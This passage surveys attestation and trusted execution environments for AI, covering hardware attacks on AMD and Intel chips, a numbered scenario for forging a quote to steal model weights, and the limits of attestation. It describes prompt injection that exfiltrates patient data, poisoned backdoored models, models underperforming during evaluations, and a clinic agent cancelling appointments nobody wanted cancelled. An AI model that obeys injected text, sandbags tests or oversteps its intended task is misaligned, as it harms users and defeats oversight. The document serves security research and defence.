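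Several related attacks appeared in 2026. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) describe Fabricked, and *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack from the same group. *SKYFALL* comes from a team at ETH Zurich and Google.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the researchers did | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | The host's software | Read and changed a VM's memory; forged reports | Firmware fix |
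| Staleus | The hypervisor | Forged the data behind a VM's report; turned on debugging | Accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Skyfall | The hypervisor | Read a VM's saved register values and a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated 12 August; platform firmware planned for November |

Fabricked works every time, according to Tom's Hardware, and so does Staleus. Mior has a different cause from Fabricked and worked on firmware released before and after AMD's fix for Fabricked. With this many separate flaws in the same part of AMD's design, there may well be more.

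Staleus also breaks the assumption that memory is current, and it doesn't need an interposer. It makes the security processor use outdated data while the rest of the chip uses newer values. Intel TDX isn't vulnerable because it doesn't rely on a separate security processor. However, DDRop did more damage on TDX than on SEV-SNP, so Intel isn't necessarily the safer choice overall.

Skyfall directly threatens the weights on the rented server, although it does not forge anything. The confidential VM has to hold the decryption key at some point, and the researchers read such a key from a test VM while it was in the processor's registers. They had changed the VM's kernel to pause at that moment. In a real attack, they say, the hypervisor could step through the VM until the key appeared.

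Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked AMD's safeguard against old firmware, which Meta's system for WhatsApp depends on. Using software alone, they extracted the secret seed used to derive the signing keys on EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. Anyone who has a chip's seed can calculate its signing key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. A firmware update probably can't fix this because the seed is part of the hardware, so a cautious verifier would have to reject the affected chips.

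### Vendors' threat models

AMD's response to an attack depends mainly on how the attacker gains access. It treated Staleus as a flaw and released fixes for Mior and Skyfall. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and issued no CVE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) applies that position to DDR5 servers. Both companies also took this position on DDRop.

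Schneier, a security expert, objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Intel replies by citing a 2021 paper, which says that when an attacker has physical access, Intel's memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection of integrity or against replayed data. So the companies didn't hide these limits from customers who read the technical papers.

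But people usually describe confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. That description fits only the staff who manage servers remotely, not those who can open one. In a large data centre these may be different people, and the TEE does make things harder for the remote staff. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways someone could still get at the hardware: a rogue technician or contractor, tampering during shipping, or an order from law enforcement. DDRop needs only a single short visit, so customers should probably treat the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks as a real gap.

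### How a forged report gets the weights

Suppose a dishonest technician at the provider wants the model weights on a rented server. The developer's key service unlocks them only for a machine that presents an acceptable attestation report.

1. The technician obtains an Intel processor's certified key, as the TEE.fail team did. It doesn't have to come from the rented server.
2. From an ordinary computer, they ask the key service for the weights' key and receive a nonce.
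3. They write a quote that contains the approved measurements, along with a hash of the nonce and of a public key they have just made, and sign it. If the service also wants GPU evidence, they get it from a genuine GPU in another machine.
4. The key service checks the quote, accepts it, and encrypts the weights' key to the technician's public key.
5. The technician decrypts the weights and can copy them anywhere.

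An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge a quote that passes all of the verifier's checks, so a key service that relies on those checks would still release the key it holds. The attacker can copy the approved measurements, because reproducible builds and transparency logs make them public. Intel's certificate for the stolen key is genuine, and it isn't on a revocation list because nobody has reported the theft. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the debug setting reads "off".

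The developer's only clue may be a mismatch between server restarts and key releases. If the server restarted four times in a month and the key service released the key five times, the extra release would be worth investigating. Revoking the processor's certificate afterwards stops further forged quotes but doesn't get the weights back. The same kind of quote could also persuade a customer to send medical records to a computer with no TEE.

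With DDRop, the technician would start a rogue VM on the machine containing the interposer. The key service would receive a genuine quote from a processor that may even be on its list of approved machines. With Mior, nobody would need to enter the building if the server has an unpatched AMD processor and the attacker controls its BIOS.

### Who holds the machine

How much these attacks matter depends on whether the party being checked also has the hardware.

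A firm that checks its own servers mostly worries about outside intruders. It controls who enters the server room, so an interposer attack would require a burglar or a disloyal employee. It can record each processor's identity on delivery and decide when to install firmware updates. Those updates matter because an intruder who controls the hypervisor and BIOS could still use an attack like Mior. Beyond that, the firm mainly has to trust the chip makers. The city is more exposed to physical attacks because it can't guard its roadside cameras.

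A customer who checks a host still depends on its operator for the building, the staff, the BIOS and prompt updates. The customer can have a verifier reject old firmware, but can't tell whether somebody has opened the server. A large cloud provider has a reputation to lose and limits which employees may touch the machines. The *permissionless* networks that Chuang and colleagues studied, however, let anyone join with a home computer that passes attestation. BuilderNet, one of the systems they attacked, is part of Ethereum's infrastructure and processes millions of dollars a month. An operator there could easily justify spending $1,000 on an attack, and has as much time with the machine as they want.

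The hardest case is a regulator checking an AI developer. The regulator might want proof that the developer runs only approved models, or that every request goes through a safety filter. The developer owns the machines, employs the guards and can easily afford an interposer. It may also have a strong motive to cheat, especially if a treaty restricts what it can build.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that auditors could build on products that companies already sell. The paper came out of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI. When a phone connects to a private AI service from Apple, Google or WhatsApp, its software checks the server's attestation, and an auditor would do much the same. The companies want these products to work, so they have their own reasons to solve the technical problems. An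 auditor could also confirm, without reading users' conversations, that safety filters and access controls are running.

The alternatives seem to take longer to develop or need more computation. Gloria Z notes that proposed chips designed specifically for AI governance tend to have long lead times. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

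Gloria Z still considers *hardware auditability* the biggest problem. A regulator can read the source code behind a measurement, but it can't easily look inside a finished chip and confirm that the circuits match the maker's description. This is a remote worry for an ordinary customer but a serious one when two governments check each other, because the chip's maker may answer to one of them. The other would then be relying on a signature that its rival might be able to get the maker to fake.

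Unlike a cloud customer, a regulator has the power to inspect. It could require seals on the servers, keep its own cameras in the room, send inspectors without notice, or insist that the machines stay in a building it guards. These measures address the physical attacks, and a TEE would then reduce how much the inspectors have to watch. A quote from a machine that only the developer guards is weak evidence if the developer is determined to cheat.

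### Guarded sites and proof of location

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so they in effect expect data centres to protect against them. Locks, cameras and background checks make it harder to install an interposer. The operator should also inspect servers on arrival and after each repair, because someone could add the device during shipping or repair. Customers can't verify any of these measures cryptographically, so they have to trust an auditor or the provider, although the TEE was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

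Proof of location at least ties a report to a guarded site. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting schemes that show a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or that accept only listed processors. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold to show which machines they control. The key service could then reject a quote signed with a key from an attacker's own server.

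A list of approved processors is useful against outsiders, but it doesn't stop the dishonest technician in a listed data centre, who could extract a listed processor's key and forge quotes that carry an approved identity. The list also needs a trustworthy author, and for the rented server the author is probably the provider.

### Combining elements from two vendors

The key service could require valid evidence from two elements made by different companies, such as an Intel TDX quote and a quote from a separate TPM. An attacker would have to forge both, so a flaw at one company wouldn't be enough. But TEE.fail showed with the NVIDIA evidence that two genuine-looking reports help little unless something the attacker can't fake ties both to the same machine. A technician with access to the server could also attack both elements in one visit.

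Another option is to send the same request to an Intel server and an AMD server and compare the answers. An attacker would have to compromise both to change an answer unnoticed. The comparison needs some tolerance, because language models can give slightly different results on different hardware. The method is a poor way to protect secrets, however, because an attacker needs to break only one server to read the data sent to both, such as a customer's medical records.

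Splitting a key works better. The developer picks a random value $k_1$ and calculates

$$k_2 = k \oplus k_1,$$

where $k$ is the weights' key and $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit. One key service in an Intel TEE stores $k_1$, another in an AMD TEE stores $k_2$, and neither value reveals anything about $k$ alone. An attacker who breaks into one service gets nothing useful. The server that runs the model still has to put the two parts together, though, so this protects the key services and not the server. It also doesn't help if both services accept the same forged quote.

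### Stronger memory protection

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode stores a short check value with each small block of memory. According to Intel (2025), the processor computes this value from the encrypted data, the address, a secret key and a marker for whether the block belongs to a TEE. This catches data that has been altered or moved to another address. Intel says the mode gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and it blocks DDRop's attack on other customers' VMs. The check values take up space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so the memory becomes somewhat less reliable.

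The calculation doesn't include when the processor wrote the data, so an old block with its old check value still passes at its original address. The mode therefore can't guarantee that memory is current.

To guarantee that each read returns the latest data written, the processor could keep a counter for each memory block and a hash tree over the counters, with the root inside the chip. The tree over the model's weights is similar, but the weights don't change, whereas every write to memory would require updating this tree up to the root. With 64-byte blocks and eight children per node, a tree for 512 MB would have eight levels, and one for 1 TB would have twelve. Keeping the upper levels inside the chip saves only some of this work.

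Chuang and colleagues explain that the older SGX on PCs supported 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supported up to 1 TB but dropped protection against replayed data. They want more research into combining the larger memory with the stronger protection. That would take new processors, because Intel has told them that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing ones.

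Better tamper detection in the chip wouldn't do the same job. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD plans to add a tamper-sensing layer to some Versal chips, with samples due in the second half of 2027. Versal chips aren't server processors, and an interposer sits on the memory connection without touching the chip. The layer might better suit a device like the camera, since a thief can take its chip to a laboratory.

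### Updates, revocation and damage control

Hardware makers have a working procedure for fixing firmware flaws. In its version, *TCB Recovery*, Intel adds corrected components to the trusted computing base (TCB), as its *Platform Security Guidance* describes. Server owners install these components, and verifiers can then reject machines that lack them.

Mior became public in November 2026, a month before AMD planned to send the platform firmware to server makers, and owners would get their updates only after that. During such a gap, a verifier must either reject most of its servers or accept machines with a published flaw.

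Stolen keys are harder to deal with because somebody has to notice the theft. Every quote signed with a processor's key can be traced to that processor's certificate, so a verifier should be suspicious if the same processor appears to be running in ten places at once. This check wouldn't catch a thief who used the key only once, to get one set of weights.

System designers can also limit what an attacker gets from one compromised machine. Secret Network's enclaves shared a master key, so compromising one enclave compromised the whole network. A service that creates a new key for each connection exposes less. Model weights are harder to protect this way, because every server that runs the model needs all of them.

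The following table sets the assumptions for a TEE beside their counterparts for a TPM and a SIM:

| Assumption | TEE | TPM | SIM or other secure element |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker issued and guarded the keys honestly | WireTap and TEE.fail extracted Intel keys; Shen and Qin extracted an AMD seed | TPM-FAIL recovered signing keys in 2019 | Researchers extracted a Kigen eSIM's identity key in 2025 |
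| Hardware and firmware are correct | Mior, Fabricked, Staleus and Skyfall broke AMD's SEV-SNP | The slot-reuse flaw let attackers get a false key certified | Java Card flaws gave an applet access to the chip's memory |
| Nobody with physical access interferes | Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop used the memory connection | Attackers can tap or reset a discrete chip | A thief can move a removable card to another device |
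| Memory contents are current | DDRop, Battering RAM and Staleus brought back old data | The 2026 Berlin attack restored an old count of PIN guesses | Storage is inside the chip, away from any memory connection |
| The maker revokes compromised keys in time | Nobody may notice a theft, and memory-connection flaws have no patch | Firmware updates are rare and slow to reach machines | Kigen's certificates were valid for 100 years |

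## What a passed check says about the AI system's behaviour

If nobody has attacked the hardware, the keys are genuine and the verifier makes no mistakes, a customer of the rented server knows that the approved kernel, inference software and weights are running where the provider can't reach them. This doesn't establish whether the model's answers are safe to act on.

### Three failures in which every measurement matches

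A system can pass the check and still be vulnerable to *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Suppose a hospital asks the model on the server to summarise a patient's file, and a letter from outside the hospital contains a line of white text telling the model to copy the patient's address into a web link. The model follows the instruction, and the address leaves the hospital when somebody opens the link. No digest changes, because the measurements cover the software and weights but not input such as the letter.

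In 2025 the EchoLeak exploit showed that one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, explain that a TEE wouldn't prevent this because a model that follows an injected instruction leaks the data through its own permitted outputs.

The city's vision model could have a *backdoor*. Somebody could poison the supplier's training data so that the finished model counts vehicles correctly except those with a certain sticker. The supplier would sign the model file without knowing this, and the city would store the file's digest as the reference value. Every camera would then pass every check because the backdoor is in the approved file.

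An AI system can also misuse legitimate permissions. Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent edit its appointment calendar and asks it to shorten the waiting list. The agent cancels the appointments of patients who have missed one before. Its login is valid and its software is the approved version, but the clinic did not want those appointments cancelled.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes two verdicts for each action: whether it had valid authorisation and whether the machine's quote matched. This would expose an authorised action that came from a machine running the wrong model. However, the clinic's cancellations would still receive the best possible pair of verdicts, "Authorised" and "Attested".

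### Signing a property of a model

Some researchers therefore use the hardware to sign the result of a test as well as the identity of the model. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, started from *model cards*, the short documents in which developers report a model's accuracy and training. Readers have to take the developer's word for them. Laminator computes the figures inside an SGX enclave:

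1. The enclave loads the model $M$ and the test set $D$, and hashes both as it reads them.
2. A measured script runs the test and calculates the accuracy $a$.
3. The enclave puts a hash of the result into its quote, which amounts to a signed statement of $(H(M), H(D), a)$.

The verifier keeps a list of which enclaves it accepts for each property, because a developer could otherwise write an enclave script that always reports a score of 99%. Other enclaves sign statements about a model's fairness, its resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, and the data and settings used to produce it.

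A customer can combine signed statements about the same model. If one enclave signs that the model with digest $H(M)$ scored 86%, and another signs that this model produced a certain answer, the customer knows that the answer came from a model with that score.

The score still depends on the test set. A developer could choose an easy one and still get a valid signature, so Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certifiers to vouch for the data. They also worked with small models on an ordinary processor. The largest was 59 MB, about three times the size of the camera's model and a tiny fraction of the server's.

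*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models, using an Intel TDX confidential VM and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Measured software in the VM hashes the inputs, runs the operation, hashes the outputs, and adds the GPU's report to the evidence.

Training data was harder to handle. It may not fit in protected memory, so the VM reads it from a disk that the host controls, usually in random order. A PCR-style chain of hashes would give a different result for each order. Their system instead multiplies the hashes together:

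$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is record number $i$ and $q$ is a very large prime. With toy hashes of 12, 35 and 58 and $q = 97$, the product modulo $q$ is 13 in any order. Each hash includes the record's number, so a host that returns record 7 when the VM requested record 3 changes the result.

The table gives the running times, all on hardware already in confidential mode. The percentages compare each time with that of the same job without the added evidence.

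| Operation | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data read from disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, data read from disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama 3.1 8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Testing it on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 3% |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Single-inference test | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

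The paper reports the last increase as 66% because it divides the added time by the longer time, but the job took three times as long. Hashing the 15 GB model took about 27 seconds of that. A server that hashed its weights once and kept them in protected memory could presumably avoid most of this delay.

The signed record for quantisation lets a customer confirm that the 25 GB file came from the original 100 GB through a known conversion, without repeating that conversion. The record doesn't show whether the smaller model behaves like the original. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their threat model, so somebody who can forge a quote with an interposer can also forge evidence of a property.

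### Binding a safety benchmark to the weights

Audits add a conflict of interest. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and an auditor doesn't want to reveal its questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a separate work from the similarly named 2026 paper, put both into a TEE:

1. **Prepare.** If the model is too big for the TEE, the developer sends it in encrypted form to a TEE that quantises it and signs the hashes of both versions.
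2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's quote, then upload the encrypted model, test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox. It publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the audit's hash and the score in a transparency log.
3. **Inference.** A TEE that serves customers loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

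The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, 2.4% of its answers were toxic, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit version.

It generated 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on a GPU, because the enclave had no GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches its figures for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the ratio to perhaps five. The MMLU result in the table above is more encouraging, since signing that test added 12 seconds.

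A more lasting problem is that the design lets a developer audit a quantised version of the model and deploy the full one, treating the first as a valid approximation of the second. The two versions differed by 7.5 points on MMLU, though the prototype also gave the quantised version less room for text. An attacker can build a model that behaves differently after quantisation. A confidential GPU reduces the need to audit a quantised version, and customers should insist on a score for the weights they actually use.

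Relying on the result also requires trusting Amazon, which makes the TEE and runs the machine. Repeating the audit on several companies' TEEs would let each customer choose whom to trust, but it would put the weights and the questions at greater risk.

### From a score to a claim about security

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a 500-question audit, and the signed score is genuine. Its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

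$$(1 - p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.006$$

If the server received 100,000 harmful requests, it might comply with 600 of them. This estimate also assumes that the requests resemble the test questions, whereas attackers look for ones that don't. The city's backdoored vision model would do well on any test set in which no vehicle has the sticker. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. Such a model could hide a dangerous ability, and the signature on its score would still be valid.

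Scores also vary by chance. The 4-bit Llama model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in three set-ups without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random sampling of its answers. A developer could therefore repeat an audit and publish only the best run. The log would have to record every audit when it starts, so that readers can tell when a result is missing.

The system can also change after the audit. An operator might add a system prompt that tells the model to be less cautious, or a tool that sends email. Neither change alters the hash of the weights, so the old score still appears to apply. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* avoids part of this problem by including the prompt template and scoring rubric in what an outsider can check. Its system also hashes each applicant's document twice, once as received and once after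 software has removed hidden text and metadata, and records anything that looked like an injected instruction. Even so, the paper claims only that the right model and rubric processed the right input, not that the decision was fair.

A customer could reasonably demand a new audit whenever the prompt or the tools change. This is practical if the benchmark takes minutes. It is harder for systems whose operators change the prompt every day, and an audit can't cover in advance every document users will upload.

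### Proving that a safety filter ran

A safety filter checks each request or answer as it occurs, but a user can't tell whether a developer really runs the filter it advertises. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system to prove it:

1. The developer puts an open-source filter, inside a wrapper program that controls the agent's inputs and outputs, into a TEE.
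2. The TEE measures the wrapper and the filter. The developer then loads the private agent, which stays unmeasured so that nobody can copy its design.
3. For each message $x$, the wrapper runs the agent under the filter, produces a response $r$, and requests a signed report that contains $H(x, r)$.
4. The user compares the report's measurement with the published code, and its hash with the message and response.

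Jin and colleagues tested it with the open-source agent OpenClaw on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Their two filters were Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

| Step | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing a response to a ToxicChat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
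| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing a response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Creating the report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. A chat user would wait about a second longer in all for a response with a Llama Guard check. The server cost $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave must hold its whole software environment in memory. In simulated attacks, verification caught every altered filter, report and response.

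But Llama Guard 3 found only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test, so 46 out of 100 would have passed with a valid proof that the filter had checked them. Of the messages it did flag, 41% were harmless. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety, for these reasons:

- The filter makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it.
- A dishonest developer can study the open-source filter and write an agent that gets round it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice and still presents a valid proof.
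- If the wrapper has a bug, the unmeasured agent might run commands inside the TEE and switch the filter off. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of text prompts.

In the paper's set-up, Llama Guard 3 and the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, both ran on outside services. The attestation report proves that the wrapper sent its requests to those services, but users have to decide whether to trust the services to run the right weights.

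One recommendation is that users require a well-tested filter, chosen through shared benchmarks and attempts to break it. That seems sensible, although attackers study the best-known filters most.

### Agents, whose state keeps changing

A launch measurement describes an agent before it has read its first email. After that, the agent stores notes, calls tools, retrieves documents and passes tasks to other agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that its system prompt, credentials and access to tools can all change while the weights stay the same. Much of this can still be recorded:

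| Part of the agent | What the system can record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tools | Digests, checked before each run | Whether a tool returns true or harmless text |
| Memory | A new digest after each change | Whether an attacker planted one of the notes |
| Retrieved documents | The digest and source of each | Whether the text contains hidden instructions |
| Conversation | A hash of all earlier messages, as in PAL\*M's chat test | Whether a message misled the model |
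| Actions | A signed log | Why the agent chose them |

These records are most useful after an agent has misbehaved, when an investigator can use them to see which document it read beforehand. They have to be fresh as well as signed, because the host could give a restarting agent an old copy of its memory whose digest is still genuine.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that runs just before each call to the model. It compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with stored values, and refuses to run the agent if any of them differs. The check exists only as a simulation. It runs in the same process as the rest of the software and produces no signed report, so an attacker who controlled a real machine could fake it. It also doesn't run again when a request moves on to an agent in another organisation.

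When agents pass tasks to one another, signed attestation reports can identify the code at each step, but Forough and colleagues point out that they can't show whether the task still matches what the user originally intended. *Who Governs the Machine?* adds that a series of individually authorised steps can lead to an outcome that nobody approved.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, check what an agent does instead of what it is. They worked on shared supercomputers, where an agent inherits all its user's access rights. A scientist who belongs to three projects might start an agent for one of them, and a poisoned data file could then direct it to the other two. Their system, AEGIS, works like this:

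1. It turns the task into a list of limits, such as which folders, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send.
2. A program on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed reports to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the reports with the limits. It also looks for one agent leaving data where another picks it up.
4. If the agent breaks a limit, the system can slow it down, suspend it or stop it.

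With reports every second, AEGIS typically detected attacks in under a second, and it caught all four types that Li and colleagues tried. The limits alone caught 75%. Catching the rest took an extra layer that recognises known attack patterns, which new attacks might avoid. AEGIS raised no false alarms in the harmless tasks tested.

Detection comes after the act, so some data can escape. A one-gigabit-per-second connection carries about 125 MB each second. An attacker can also stay within the limits, for example by sending a small amount of data through the agent's permitted connection to its language model. Otsuka and colleagues similarly object that an agent can obey every behavioural rule while pursuing the wrong goal. Tight limits still reduce the harm, and requiring the agent to get approval for cancellations would have helped the clinic.

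AEGIS assumes that the attacker doesn't control the operating system. A measured boot or a confidential VM could support that assumption by showing that the approved monitoring program was running when the agent started.

An investigator also can't always reproduce what the agent did. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* suggests recording the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. Even then, parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

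### Comparison with zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data in it. A model's developer could use one to prove that particular weights produced an answer while keeping the weights secret. The proof depends on mathematics and correct proving software, so the customer doesn't have to trust Intel, AMD or the people guarding the server, and an interposer can't produce a false proof.

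The main obstacle is computing time. Duddu and colleagues cite 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 training records with logistic regression, a very simple model. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to verify a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network. Their own method added 24 minutes in total to a training run that took nearly seven hours. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, such as the one on the rented server.

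The proofs also protect different secrets than a TEE does. Whoever produces the proof normally has to run the model on the readable input, so the provider would see the hospital's records. A TEE is meant to prevent that.

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same gap between integrity and behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent that steals data from a database after an attacker hijacks it through prompt injection. A proof that the agent had permission to use the database would still be mathematically valid.

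*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also points out that proving a piece of code has a safety property doesn't show that the agent a customer is talking to runs that code. A TEE's quote can show this. For agents whose code is secret, the survey suggests having a language model in a TEE read the code, look for backdoors and known flaws, and sign a score for the code's hash. A customer could then check the score without seeing the code. The reviewing model can be fooled too, so the score would be only as good as the model's ability to find deliberately hidden backdoors.
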